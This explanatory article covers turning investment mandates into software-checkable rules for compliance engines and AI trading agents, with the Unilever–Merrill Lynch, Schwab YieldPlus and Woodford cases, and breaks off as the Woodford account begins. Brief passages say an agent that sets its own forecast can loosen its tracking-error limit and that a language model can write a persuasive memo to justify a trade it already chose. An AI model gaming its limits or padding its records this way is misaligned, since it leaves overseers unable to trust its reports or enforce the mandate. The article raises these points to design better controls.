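# Turning Written Investment Mandates into Rules That Software Agents Must Obey

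## What an investment mandate says and how software checks it

An investment mandate is the written set of terms on which a person or firm manages somebody else's money. When the trustees of a pension fund hand $100 million to an investment manager, for example, the mandate sets out what the manager should aim for, which assets the manager may buy and how much risk the manager may take. Most mandates combine exact limits, such as a ceiling of 5% on holdings in any one company, with words that call for judgement, such as "prudent" and "suitable". Compliance software already checks many of the exact limits, but people still decide what is prudent or suitable.

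AI agents have begun to take over parts of the manager's work. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that gathers information, decides what to do and acts through other software, for instance by placing an order to buy shares. Before software can enforce a mandate on an agent, someone has to turn the text into rules that a machine can check. The machine-checkable version of a mandate or clause is called its encoding.

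### Who writes a mandate, and in which document

In an investment policy statement (IPS), an investor sets out its objectives, the assets it permits, the limits on them and who is responsible for each task. *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), a guide from the CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, includes sample wording for a pension trust. In that sample, the trust's retirement board writes, approves and updates the statement, the chief investment officer and staff advise the board and monitor the portfolio, and every outside firm the trust hires must accept the document in writing. The guide advises against templates because text that fits every investor tends to leave out what matters to a particular one.

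An IPS can be quite loose. In 1994 guidance, the US Department of Labor described it as a written statement that gives those responsible for a plan's investments "guidelines or general instructions". Even a loose IPS can be binding, however. Fidelity's *Investment policy statement considerations*, a guide for employers, notes that not every American retirement plan has an IPS. But if a plan adopts one, departing from it may count as a violation of ERISA, the federal law on private-sector pensions.

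An investment management agreement (IMA) is a contract between an investor and one manager. The NAPF (2015), then the trade body for British pension funds, explains in its guide to these contracts that the limits usually sit in a schedule at the back titled "Investment Guidelines". The schedule covers the objectives, the strategy for reaching them and the restrictions on the manager. Within those restrictions, the manager buys and sells without asking the pension fund's trustees. The trustees' investment consultant negotiates the guidelines, and lawyers negotiate the rest, especially who pays when something goes wrong. A standard form of the contract exists, but managers prefer their own versions, so the wording varies widely between accounts.

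A fund prospectus serves investors who pool their money. They join on standard terms, without negotiating, and the fund appoints a manager for all of them. The limits in the prospectus are still binding. In a circular in force since January 2025, Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, treats these limits, "quantitative or qualitative", as investment rules on the same footing as the limits in legislation.

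The same manager may answer to several of these texts at once. Under the Texas Pension Review Board's *IPS Example Template* (2024), managers follow the guidelines in their management agreement. Under Allegheny County's *Investment Policy Statement* (2024), which governs a real pension fund in Pennsylvania, the guidelines for each manager are in the IPS itself, and the agreement sets out the manager's responsibilities. According to the NAPF, British law also requires a manager to invest "with a view to giving effect" to the trustees' statement of investment principles. Yet managers are reluctant to promise compliance with that statement in the contract, because the trustees can change it without them. Anyone who encodes a mandate therefore first has to find out which documents make it up and which version of each is in force.

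### Numeric, classification and evaluative clauses

A numeric clause states a quantity and a threshold. One of the CFA Institute's sample clauses covers securities lending, in which a fund lends out its shares for a fee and takes collateral in return. Under this clause, one type of collateral agreement may never expose the fund by more than 15% to a single counterparty. A computer needs a numerator, a denominator and a comparison to check the limit, and the clause supplies most of these.

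The effect of a classification clause depends on how somebody has categorized each asset. For example, the CFA Institute's fictional Lottagood Foundation refuses to invest in businesses that derive any revenue from producing nuclear power or selling armaments. The arithmetic is trivial because the threshold is zero. The hard part is deciding whether a company that makes radar parts for both airliners and fighter jets sells armaments. Once somebody has entered that decision in a database, software can apply the clause thousands of times a day without adding errors of its own, but it will repeat any error in the label.

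An evaluative clause calls for judgement, because no data field records whether it has been met. In another sample, the trustees of Ivy University consider risk "to be a resource to be deployed prudently". The NAPF's minimum standard for any manager, to act in good faith and with reasonable skill and care, is also evaluative.

Real clauses often combine a number with terms that require judgement, so they can look more precise than they are. The CFA Institute offers a liquidity rule for a college endowment under which at least 10% of the assets should be in instruments that the endowment can quickly convert to cash "with no significant adverse change in value". The clause does not specify how many days "quickly" means or how large a loss is "significant". A programmer has to supply both figures before software can determine which assets count toward the 10%.

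Drafters can also make an evaluative clause checkable by software by naming who decides whether it is met. The guide's sample clause on foreign securities allows only issuers from countries with "sufficient legal protections" for shareholders, as determined by the investment committee and its lawyers. The phrase is vague, but the committee has the authority to interpret it. It decides once which countries qualify and lists them, and the software checks each issuer's country against that list.

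### A mandate in five clauses

A small fictitious mandate makes the differences easier to follow. A pension fund with $100 million gives its manager five instructions.

| Clause | Kind | Can a machine check it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager shall act prudently. | Evaluative | No |
| 2. Investments shall suit members who will retire in about ten years. | Evaluative | No |
| 3. No more than 5% of the fund in one issuer, | Numeric | Yes |
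| and no undue concentration in any industry. | Evaluative, resting on a classification | No |
| 4. The fund shall stay liquid. | Evaluative | No |
| 5. The manager shall buy nothing closed to pension plans. | Classification | Yes, if each security carries the right label |

The issuer limit is easy to check. In a $100 million fund, the 5% limit is $5 million. If the fund already holds $4.6 million of a company's bonds and the manager orders another $600,000, the total would be $5.2 million, so software can refuse the order. Someone must still decide whether a parent company and its subsidiary count as one issuer. Software can check clause 5 if a reliable source records which securities cannot be sold to pension plans. The mandate itself does not list them.

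The other clauses contain no limit that software can compare with the portfolio. Clause 2 contains a number, ten years, but it describes the members and does not limit the portfolio. "Undue" in clause 3 implies that some concentration is acceptable, but the clause does not specify which of the existing measures of concentration to use. Courts have worked out the legal meaning of "prudently" in disputes over how careful professionals behave, but that meaning does not include a formula.

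### Guideline coding

Asset managers already translate mandates into software, which they call guideline coding. Rao (2024), in *Guideline coding*, defines it as capturing a client's restrictions in a compliance engine, a program that tests trades and holdings against stored rules. Bloomberg AIM, Charles River and BlackRock's Aladdin are widely used compliance engines. The client relationship manager sends the guidelines to the compliance team, where an analyst picks a template for each restriction, using a prohibition template for "do not invest" and an exposure template for a percentage limit. The analyst then fills in the logic and tests the new rule with trial trades and model portfolios.

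One sentence in a mandate can be coded as many different rules. Wadhwa (2019), in *Challenges faced in coding of investment restrictions*, gives the example of a guideline that caps real estate investment trusts (REITs, companies that own property and trade like shares) at 25%. The analyst must decide whether the cap applies at all times or only at purchase, whether crossing it should block the trade or just produce a warning, and whether the 25% is a share of total assets or of the equity holdings alone. If the mandate doesn't define a REIT, the analyst must also choose among three commercial classification schemes. In that case, these choices allow 24 different rules (2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and Wadhwa lists further choices.

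The choices change what the manager may do. Suppose the $100 million fund had $60 million in shares, including $18 million in REITs. The REITs would be 18% of total assets, which is within the cap, but 30% of the shares, which would breach it. The CSSF requires the prospectus or founding documents of Luxembourg funds to state the basis of calculation, but the parties to a private contract have to think of specifying it themselves.

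Rao and Wadhwa both write for Acuity Knowledge Partners, which sells guideline coding as a service, so neither has a reason to make the work look easy. Linedata, which sells compliance software, similarly says that turning mandates into rules is "still largely manual in many firms". It is testing an AI tool that scans a mandate, picks out passages that look like restrictions and suggests a rule for each, which a compliance officer then confirms, changes or rejects. In Linedata's early tests, the tool found 95% of the relevant passages in sample documents. That figure doesn't show whether the tool would pick the right one of the 24 REIT rules, which the officer would still have to check.

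### Checks before and after the trade

A pre-trade check tests an order before the manager sends it to the market, and can block the order to prevent a breach. A post-trade check examines the portfolio afterwards to find breaches that the first check didn't prevent. The CSSF requires both. A fund must run the post-trade check at the latest when it next calculates its net asset value (the worth of its assets minus its debts), and the check must also establish how any breach came about.

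That last task matters because a fund can exceed a limit without trading. Suppose the example fund holds $4.8 million of one company's shares, or 4.8% of its value. If the shares rise 10% and nothing else changes, the holding becomes about 5.3% of the fund. If the share price instead stays the same but the fund pays out $5 million in pensions from its cash, the holding becomes 5.05% of the remaining $95 million. Both cases are passive breaches, in which a fund exceeds a limit because prices or the fund's size changed, not because of a trade. Pre-trade checks cannot prevent them because there is no order to block.

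Mandates differ on what a manager must do when market movements push a portfolio outside its limits. The NAPF observes that the manager is usually not in breach of contract in this case, and tells trustees to decide in advance whether the manager must correct the position at once or may choose the moment. The EU's directive on retail funds, in its chapter *Obligations Concerning the Investment Policies of UCITS*, requires a fund to make the correction a priority in its sales while "taking due account" of investors' interests, which can be a reason not to sell a holding quickly in a falling market. The CFA Institute's sample clause on asset classes is much stricter. Suppose the target for shares is 40% and the permitted range is five points either way. If shares reach 46%, the chief investment officer has at most two business days to bring them back to within 2.5 points of the target, half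 the permitted deviation. Software could enforce that clause without asking anyone, but it would need a person to judge whether a sale takes due account of investors' interests.

Who bears a loss also depends on whether the breach is active or passive. Under the CSSF's circular, a breach is active if the fund could have foreseen or avoided it, or if it results from human error or a technical failure. A fund that loses money through an active breach must receive compensation, and it keeps any profit from the forbidden investment. A passive breach requires neither the loss calculation nor a report to the regulator.

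Limits also differ in strength. A hard constraint is a limit the manager may not breach, whatever the gain. A soft target is a limit or goal the manager may miss, provided they report and explain the miss. The CFA Institute's counterparty limit is plainly hard because it includes the words "in no instance". Its sample return goal of at least 5% a year after inflation can only be soft, because no manager can guarantee it. The college endowment's liquidity rule is more ambiguous. At least 10% of the assets "should" be easy to sell, and a coder has to guess whether the software must block an order that breaches the rule or only send an email. Compliance teams often add their own warnings slightly below the hard limit, so that a manager can act before breaching it.

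### What makes an encoding faithful

An encoding is faithful if it allows exactly the actions that the mandate's writers meant to allow. Let *M* be the set of actions the writers meant to allow, and *E* the set the encoding allows. The software wrongly permits any action that is in *E* but not in *M*, and wrongly blocks any action that is in *M* but not in *E*.

Rao describes an August 2024 case of the first error. An American client's guidelines allowed at most 5% in bonds rated BBB, the lowest band of investment grade, "at the time of purchase". The manager bought a newly issued bond that was not yet rated but that the market expected to be rated BBB. The coded rule covered only rated bonds, so the purchase passed the pre-trade check. When the rating arrived, the post-trade check showed the fund above 5%. The manager sold another BBB bond to get back under the limit, the client received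 compensation for the costs, and the compliance team rewrote the rule to include unrated securities.

A rule can match the wording of a clause and still fail to carry out its intent. The original rule arguably followed the text to the letter, since the bond was not rated BBB at the time of purchase. But everyone involved seems to have treated the purchase as an active breach and the rule as a coding error, because the client had wanted to limit a level of risk and the bond carried that risk from the first day.

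The second error is easier to notice, since a manager will usually complain when the software blocks an order, but it also does harm. Wadhwa gives the example of a client's list of forbidden companies. If the analyst blocks only the named issuer, the manager can buy a bond from another company in the same group. If the analyst blocks the ultimate parent instead, the rule may cover far too many companies, because the People's Republic of China is listed as the ultimate parent of many Chinese companies. The rule then produces so many false alarms that a tired reviewer can miss a real violation and let a forbidden trade through.

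A mandate's authors did not always have a single meaning in mind. They may never have thought about unrated bonds, or two trustees may have signed the same sentence with different ideas of "liquid". A faithful rule then matches what they would have said if asked, and often the easiest way to find out is to ask them.

### When the trader is an AI agent

So far, few asset managers have given AI agents real authority over portfolios. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 131 managers, in which 55% had built AI into at least one investment process but only 5% had given it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, on the same survey, adds that AI is far more common in research than in building portfolios or executing trades. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey*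 (2026) found that three in four asset managers and private equity firms require a person to validate their agents' output.

These surveys date from early in the year, and 91% of Mercer's respondents planned to use more AI within twelve months. Professionals were still cautious in November. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said the risk of rogue agents would protect their jobs for a while. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), the deputy investment chief of the fund manager Acadian described AI-driven execution under human oversight. Some private investors, however, already use agents to manage real money, according to *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026).

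Research has gone further than practice. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, collected 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, of which 80 tested a complete system whose decisions fed into a real or simulated market. Only 47 of those 80 reported how they accounted for trading costs. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting as supervised assistants or trading within tight constraints. The mandate is the obvious source of those constraints.

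Existing checks are not timed for an agent, which can trade faster and more often than a person. The CSSF generally accepts that a fund tests its diversification limits only when it calculates its net asset value. The exception is funds that trade heavily between calculations, which need controls suited to the frequency and complexity of their trading, within the day if necessary. A fund run by a busy agent would probably fall under this exception. Speed also increases the harm a coding error can do. Where a human manager might buy one unrated bond through a gap in a rule, an agent seeking yield could buy fifty in an afternoon, without any bad intent, because the rule did not block them.

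For this reason, much of the engineering effort goes into runtime enforcement, in which software outside the agent blocks or corrects its actions as it takes them. A pre-trade check does this for orders. An agent may also be able to move cash, open accounts or change settings. Runtime enforcement can cover those actions too, often through rules written in a policy language, a formal language for permitting and forbidding actions.

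An agent also reads the mandate itself. A compliance engine applies only the rules that an analyst has entered, which don't include clauses such as "act prudently" that no one has managed to code. A language model can process the whole document, including those clauses, and might well have recognised that a bond about to receive a BBB rating belonged under the BBB limit. The agent's interpretation can therefore conflict with the engine's rules, in which case the engine prevails, even if it is wrong. In the example mandate, the engine has no rules for clauses 1, 2 and 4 and half of clause 3, so compliance with them depends on the agent's interpretation alone unless a person reviews the order first.

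## Prudence: the Unilever pension fund's case against Merrill Lynch

Clause 1 of the example mandate, "The manager shall act prudently", gives software nothing to measure. A common workaround is to replace prudence with a number, such as a limit on how far the portfolio's return may fall behind a benchmark, the index or mix of indices against which the client judges the manager. In late 2001 the Unilever pension fund and its former manager, Merrill Lynch, spent 28 days in London's High Court over one such limit. They agreed on the returns but disagreed about how much risk the manager could take under the limit.

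### A 3% tolerance and a 10% shortfall

Mercury Asset Management had managed money since 1987 for the Unilever Superannuation Fund, the consumer goods company's £4 billion British pension fund. The fund's original instructions to Mercury were almost entirely evaluative. Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the case, quotes them in the pensions magazine IPE. Mercury was to maximise long-term returns at a level of risk "normally associated with a balanced approach to fund management".

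From January 1997, a new contract replaced that wording with numerical terms. Mercury was to beat a tailor-made benchmark by 1% a year, measured over at least three years. The contract also set a downside tolerance. *The Unilever/MAM Case* (2002), by the law firm Herbert Smith, reports that the parties did not expect the portfolio to trail its benchmark by more than 3% over any four consecutive quarters "in normal circumstances".

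Mercury missed the tolerance in the first year. According to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001), the portfolio returned 9.9% in 1997 while the benchmark rose 17.8%, and in the next quarter it returned 9.8% against 11.2%. Over the fifteen months, the portfolio gained about 21% and the benchmark 31%. Press reports put the shortfall at 10.5%. Unilever ended the contract in March 1998 and later sued Merrill Lynch, the American bank that had bought Mercury in November 1997, for £130 million. The pension fund had made money throughout. *Le procès Unilever/Merrill Lynch* (Montagne, 2002) puts its gain at £200 million, against the £330 million it would have made by matching the index.

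Most of the trouble came from £600 million of British shares run by a young manager, Alistair Lennard. He held between 43 and 63 companies, with over 75% of the money in 20 of them. Euromoney's *Unilever's war drags on* reports that he thought banks were overpriced, sold all his bank shares in 1996 and, as a hedge, held six times the benchmark's weight in property. He also bought heavily into industrial companies, while his team bet that the pound would fall. The pound rose, which hurt both positions.

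Tapley explains that Unilever's claim attacked the way Lennard had combined his bets, not his view of banks or the research behind it. Unilever's barrister, Jonathan Sumption, told the court that the portfolio's performance was "sensitive to an extreme degree" to whether Lennard's judgments were right.

### What the tolerance required

Merrill argued that the 3% was a target, not a guarantee or a stop-loss, as PLANSPONSOR reported before the trial. Unilever did not allege a guarantee either. *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* (Klein, 2001) reports that Unilever wanted Mercury to set risk so that it could be 95% certain of staying within the tolerance. That allows a miss in one year out of twenty. Peter Stanyer, Mercury's head of risk control, replied that Mercury had followed the industry standard, under which a fund should miss such a tolerance in no more than one year out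 of six.

Software can enforce either version with a cap on tracking error. A portfolio's active return is its return minus the benchmark's, and its tracking error is the standard deviation of that difference, usually over a year. If active returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and tracking error σ, both in percent, then

P(more than 3% behind) = Φ((−3 − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the manager beats the benchmark by 1% on average, as the contract hoped. With a tracking error of 4%, the tolerance lies one standard deviation below the mean, and the manager misses it in about 16% of years. With a tracking error of 2%, it lies two standard deviations below, and the manager misses it in about 2.3% of years. Mercury's one year in six therefore corresponds to a tracking error of roughly 4%.

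Solving the same formula for σ gives the cap that a coder would enter for each reading. The table also includes another reading, from a risk specialist who told PLANSPONSOR that the 3% was itself the tracking error.

| Reading of the 3% tolerance | Cap if the mean is +1% | Cap if the mean is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% certain to stay within it (Unilever) | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Miss it at most one year in six (Mercury) | 4.1% | 3.1% |
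| The 3% is itself the tracking error | 3.0% | 3.0% |

According to Tapley, Unilever's side argued for a tracking error close to 2%, while Mercury had begun with 3.5% or higher. A portfolio at 3.5% would pass a check coded from Mercury's reading and fail one coded from Unilever's, although both readings come from the same sentence. In Euromoney's *A lot of money to get nowhere*, Dugald Eadie, an expert who worked on the case for Unilever, treats the two numbers in that sentence as telling a manager to finish in the top quarter of its peers and stay out of the bottom quarter. A check coded from his reading would need data on other managers but no tracking error.

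The assumed mean matters nearly as much as the probability. Stanyer conceded that Mercury had assumed its managers would beat the benchmark by 1% a year, and that the chance of a miss was 50% higher if the assumption was zero. (The formula gives a similar increase, from 16% to 23% at a tracking error of 4%.) Just Food reported that the judge, Mr Justice Colman, asked Stanyer whether his case was that a better driver is more justified in doing 90mph than 70mph. The comparison fits the arithmetic, since a manager who expects to beat the benchmark by 3% may run a tracking error of 3.6% and still be "95% certain" of respecting the tolerance. Whoever encodes such a clause for an AI agent should fix the mean in advance, preferably at zero, because an agent that chooses its own forecast can loosen its own limit.

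Mercury had also calculated its risk over calendar years, although the contract covered any four successive quarters. Three years contain nine runs of four quarters but only three calendar years, so the contract gave Mercury many more chances to miss. Even over calendar years, a tracking error of 3.5% implies roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one miss in three years. Montagne reports a similar estimate from Eadie and another expert, the American academic A. Timmerman, who put the chance of a shortfall in one of the three planned years above 30%.

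The words around the number are harder to code. Merrill argued that market conditions were unprecedented, citing the pound's unexpected rise and the influence of index investors. If so, the "normal circumstances" in which the tolerance applied may not have existed in 1997. Software would need a test for normal circumstances, which the contract did not supply. PLANSPONSOR reported that a former trustee of the pension fund admitted in court that the obligation was unclear, and that the judge suggested the target was "a pretty nebulous one".

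No court chose between the readings. In December 2001 Merrill agreed to pay a sum "without admission of liability", as The Irish Times' *Unilever, Merrill Lynch settle High Court case* reported, and the press put it at about £70 million. Lawyers expected many similar claims, but according to CMS's *Suing fund managers*, only the pension fund of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's reportedly recovered anything, also by settlement.

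### What the law means by prudence

To prove negligence in English law, a client must show that a competent manager in the same position, with the same agreed objectives, would not have done so badly. Missing a target is not enough. When CMS wrote, no reported English decision had found a fund manager negligent, so the firm borrowed a test from cases about property valuers. A valuer is liable only if the valuation falls outside the "bracket" of reasonable figures and negligence is the reason, so even a careless valuer is not liable if the figure falls inside the bracket. Timmerman addressed this kind of test directly in his opinion in the Unilever case, writing that no reasonable manager would have run the money as Mercury did.

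American law focuses on the manager's conduct. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law of 1994 that nearly every state has adopted in some form, governs private trustees. Under the act, a court evaluates each investment as part of the whole portfolio and its strategy, and judges the trustee only on the facts at the time of the decision. A risky holding can therefore be prudent, or a safe one imprudent, depending on how it suits the rest of the portfolio.

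ERISA, the federal pension law, requires the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a "prudent man" who is "familiar with such matters". A 1979 regulation, 29 CFR 2550.404a-1, describes how a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act for the plan's members) can meet that standard when choosing investments. The fiduciary must give "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts, including the investment's role in the portfolio, and must then have "acted accordingly", a phrase the regulation does not define. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) summarises the regulation and the court rulings since. Fiduciaries must compare the risk of loss and the chance of gain with those of similar alternatives. In some circumstances they must also consider diversification, the plan's need for cash and its funding goals. The courts apply a standard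 that one of them called "prudence, not prescience", and ask whether the fiduciary investigated properly.

The Department of Labor is now changing these rules. Its 2026 proposal would create a safe harbor, a set of steps that protects a fiduciary who follows them, for choosing the funds on 401(k) menus, from which employees select their own investments. The proposal names six factors to consider: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. Courts would presume that a fiduciary who properly considers them acted prudently. The final version reached the White House for review on November 5, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026).

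On November 23 the department also proposed to amend the 1979 regulation itself. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, reports that under the proposal fiduciaries could no longer use environmental or social considerations to break a tie between two investments. Officials expect that fiduciaries would rarely choose environmental or social funds. If the change takes effect, anyone who coded "prudent" for an American pension plan in 2025 would have to revisit the work, even if the plan's mandate stayed the same.

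### What a tracking-error cap lets through

The merit of a tracking-error cap as a stand-in for prudence is that it applies to the whole portfolio. Lennard could have built his positions from hundreds of small purchases, each harmless alone. A check on single orders would have passed them all, while a cap of 2.4% would probably have stopped him well before his tracking error reached 3.5%.

The cap depends on an accurate forecast of tracking error. Mercury used a standard commercial model, BARRA, which estimated risk for a month and multiplied it by the square root of 12 to get an annual figure. That method assumes that a bad month doesn't make the next one more likely to be bad. Yet Mercury's performance for Unilever was negative for eight quarters in a row, according to Tapley. If a fifth of each month's active return tended to carry over into the next, the true annual tracking error would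 be 2.4% when the forecast was 2%, and the chance of missing the tolerance would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%.

Large losses may also be more common than a bell curve implies. Under a bell curve with a mean of +1% and a tracking error of 3.5%, a year as bad as 1997 should come about once in 180 years. It is more likely that the forecast of tracking error was too low than that Mercury was so unlucky. Harman reports in an account of the trial that Stanyer had told colleagues his statistical tool was "to a degree, built on sand".

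Even a perfect forecast would pass a good deal of imprudent conduct:

- An agent could buy most of the index and leave out companies at random, with no research at all. Its tracking error would be low.
- If the benchmark is wrong for the client, the cap keeps the portfolio close to the wrong thing. A fund that falls 41% while its benchmark falls 40% is only one point behind.
- A manager can charge for active management and barely deviate from the index. In a case described in Simmons & Simmons' *Norwegian Court of Appeal reduces active management fee*, investors complained of exactly this. The court sided with them on how to measure active management, using tracking error together with active share (the part of the portfolio that differs from the index), and cut the fee. A cap sets no minimum for either.

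Forecasts based on past prices are also weak for newly listed shares, which have little price history. A fund manager who made this point in The Independent soon after the dot-com era also wanted tight limits on the size of each bet. Tracking error similarly looks low, until a crash, for strategies that earn a small, steady income in exchange for a rare large loss, such as selling insurance against a market crash.

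The cap also blocks some prudent conduct. Tracking error counts gains over the benchmark as risk, just as it counts shortfalls. More volatile markets can also cause a passive breach by pushing tracking error above the cap, and selling at once may then be imprudent.

### Coding the process or appointing a judge

Because the law examines how a manager reached a decision, a coder could encode the steps of a careful decision rather than its result. The compliance engine would block an order unless the file already contained a comparison with similar investments, a forecast of the portfolio's risk from a model the agent does not control, and, for large positions, a second person's approval. Since 1996, the Department of Labor has expected fiduciaries to run stress tests for some complex securities where appropriate, and the engine could require those too. Software can check that each record exists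 and is dated before the trade.

Such rules would have changed a good deal at Mercury. The former head of its top equities team testified that the only controls were colleagues who might talk a manager out of an idea, according to Just Food's *Mercury fund managers for Unilever subject to no formal risk controls*. Carol Galley, the senior manager in charge of the account, had handed it to Lennard and did not tell the client for nearly two years. If the contract had required both sides to sign a tracking-error figure in January 1997, they would probably have discovered their disagreement then.

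But a complete file does not prove that anyone thought carefully. Unilever's investment chief, Wendy Mayall, admitted that she had only "cast her eye over" a crucial performance report from Mercury. A workflow system would have marked the report as reviewed. The problem is worse with an AI agent. A human analyst's research memo is some evidence of work because it takes days to write, but a language model can write a persuasive one in seconds, even for a trade it has already chosen. A six-factor safe harbor has the same limitation if software checks only that each heading has text under it.

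The alternative is to leave prudence to a judge, either a person or a language model given the clause and the file. A judge can notice that the memo is padding or that two bets depend on the same currency. The Unilever trial suggests that this judgement can be expensive and uncertain. Eadie put the cost of the whole dispute at £10 million, and Colman heard 28 days of evidence but never had to decide. Montagne adds that judges are reluctant to lay down rules for managing money, because several approaches can be defensible in volatile markets. A reviewer inside a pension fund has an easier job than a court because they can ask for a safer portfolio without proving negligence, but nobody can review every order from an agent that trades all day.

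The process rules and the judge work better together. A judge who must ignore hindsight needs a dated record of what the agent knew, and only required record-keeping reliably produces one. A breach of the tracking-error cap can then trigger the judge's review. In the Unilever mandate, the trustees could have left the 1% as a soft target and written the tolerance as a forecast tracking error of at most 2.4%, from a named model, with the mean fixed at +1%. Above that level, the software would block any order that raised the forecast further, while a person reviewed the portfolio and decided whether to reduce the risk at once or wait. The mandate would also need to name that person and give them authority over both the manager and the software.

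## Concentration and liquidity limits: Schwab YieldPlus and Woodford

Clause 3 of the example mandate forbids "undue concentration in any industry", and clause 4 requires the fund to "stay liquid". Many mandates and laws replace such phrases with percentage limits that software can check. Schwab YieldPlus, an American fund, had such a limit but still put half its money into one type of security. The British Woodford fund also had one but still ran short of assets it could sell. In both cases, somebody changed what counted toward the limit without changing the percentage.

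### How to measure concentration

An issuer cap limits how much of a fund may be invested in one company or government, and an industry cap does the same for one line of business. Lawmakers have mostly written issuer caps, which need fewer definitions.

Under section 5(b)(1) of the US Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund may call itself diversified if at least 75% of its assets qualify. Cash, government securities and shares in other funds qualify automatically. Any other security counts only up to 5% of the fund's assets per issuer, and the fund may hold no more than 10% of that issuer's voting shares. Neither limit applies to the remaining 25%, so a diversified fund can hold 25% in one company and 5% in each of fifteen others. A fund also keeps its diversified status after a passive breach, meaning one not caused by a purchase.

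The European rule for retail funds, known as 5/10/40, lets a fund put up to 5% of its assets in one issuer. National authorities may raise that limit to 10%, as long as holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of the fund. Apart from exceptions such as government bonds, a fully invested fund then needs at least sixteen issuers, for example four at 10% and twelve at 5%. Companies that share consolidated accounts count as one issuer, which answers the question about parents and subsidiaries that the example mandate leaves open.

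The Herfindahl-Hirschman index condenses the whole list of holdings into one number, the sum of the squared weights:

H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

A fund with everything in one company scores 1, and a fund with *n* equal holdings scores 1/*n*. The sixteen-issuer European fund scores 4 × 0.10² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.07, about the same as fourteen equal holdings. The American fund with 25% in one company scores 0.10, the same as ten equal holdings.

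Now suppose a fund holds twenty banks at 5% each. It passes a 5% issuer cap and the 5/10/40 rule. It also passes the American test if it owns no more than 10% of any bank's votes. Its index is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, lower than the index of either of the other two funds. Yet the whole fund is in one industry, so the same index calculated over industries instead of issuers would be 1, the worst possible score.

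A simple formula shows how much that matters. If every holding has the same volatility σ, and every pair of holdings has the same correlation ρ, then

portfolio volatility = σ × √(H + (1 − H)ρ)

With σ = 30% and H = 0.05, the portfolio's volatility is about 15% if the twenty companies come from different industries and their correlation is 0.2. If they are all banks and the correlation is 0.7, it is about 25%. An issuer cap lowers only H, and with twenty holdings most of the risk already comes from ρ. An industry cap is a rough way to limit ρ, but someone must first define the industries.

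### YieldPlus and the industry that disappeared

YieldPlus was an ultra-short bond fund, designed so that changes in interest rates would barely move its price. Schwab, the American broker, marketed it as an alternative to cash. At its peak in 2007, it had $13.5 billion in more than 200,000 accounts.

The Investment Company Act requires a fund to state its policy on industry concentration and to win a shareholder vote before deviating from it, but doesn't cap the fund's exposure to an industry. The Act defines neither "industry" nor "concentrating". The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, said in a brief to the court hearing a class action by YieldPlus investors that it uses 25% of assets as the benchmark for concentration. It lets funds draw up their own list of industries, as long as the list is reasonable and no industry is so broad that it covers companies with materially different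 economics.

From November 2001, the registration statement that YieldPlus filed with the SEC limited the fund's investments in any one industry to less than 25% of its assets. It classed privately issued mortgage-backed securities as "a separate industry". These securities pass on the payments from a pool of mortgages, without a guarantee from any US government agency.

By mid-2006 the fund's managers were worried about the credit risk of corporate bonds and were buying more mortgage securities, according to the SEC's *Complaint*. Schwab's management company asked the fund's trustees to reclassify mortgage securities, and on August 29 the trustees agreed. Three days later the fund amended its prospectus to state that these securities "are not part of any industry". The 25% limit was still in force, but mortgage securities no longer counted toward it. Shareholders never voted on the change,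 and mortgage securities rose to about 50% of the fund.

The SEC alleged that the fund had passed 25% by early 2006, before the trustees met. The fund had labelled several securities inconsistently in its filings and had left whole categories, such as securities backed by commercial mortgages, out of the total. Schwab later filed the reclassification on a form for immaterial changes, which takes effect at once and which SEC staff usually don't review.

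When the credit crisis began in 2007, investors withdrew their money and the fund had to sell into a falling market. One manager wrote internally that raising cash "was like pulling teeth". Over eight months the fund's shares lost 28% of their value, and its assets shrank to $1.8 billion. It is hard to say how much of that loss came from the extra mortgage securities, nearly all of which had the top credit rating. The fund would have lost some money in the crisis anyway, and few of its other assets were about to mature.

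In January 2011 two Schwab companies agreed to pay $118,944,996 without admitting or denying the charges (SEC, 2011). The payment also settled charges of misleading marketing and weak controls on inside information, so it was not for the concentration breach alone. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, separately ordered Schwab to pay $18 million over the marketing. Two executives later paid $150,000 and $325,000, according to an SEC order on distributing the money.

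In the class action, Schwab argued that it had kept its concentration policy and "simply changed the way non-agency mortgage-backed securities are categorized". The SEC answered that the category was part of the policy, because nobody can apply an industry limit without knowing what the industries are. It added that the 25% figure appeared in the same passage as the category. By Schwab's argument, the fund could also have changed that figure without a vote.

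Schwab also objected that funds would need a vote every time a commercial classification scheme changed. The SEC called this unfounded, arguing that a fund needs a vote only if it reclassifies an industry and then invests beyond its previously stated limit. Schwab had needed no vote to create the mortgage category in 2001, because the fund stayed below 25%.

The SEC's argument is precise enough to program. Software would keep the old definition alongside the new one, test each order under both, and require a shareholder vote before any purchase that passed only under the new one. Minor revisions to an industry scheme would rarely trigger the rule. YieldPlus would have triggered it immediately, because its industry total was 0% under the new definition and above 25% under the old one.

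### Woodford's listings in Guernsey

Neil Woodford was one of Britain's best-known stock pickers when he opened the Woodford Equity Income Fund in 2014. By May 2017 the fund held £10.1 billion. Investors were entitled to their money within four business days of asking for it. Link Fund Solutions, the fund's authorised corporate director, administered and oversaw the fund, while Woodford's firm chose the investments. The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Decision Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), though Woodford disputes its findings.

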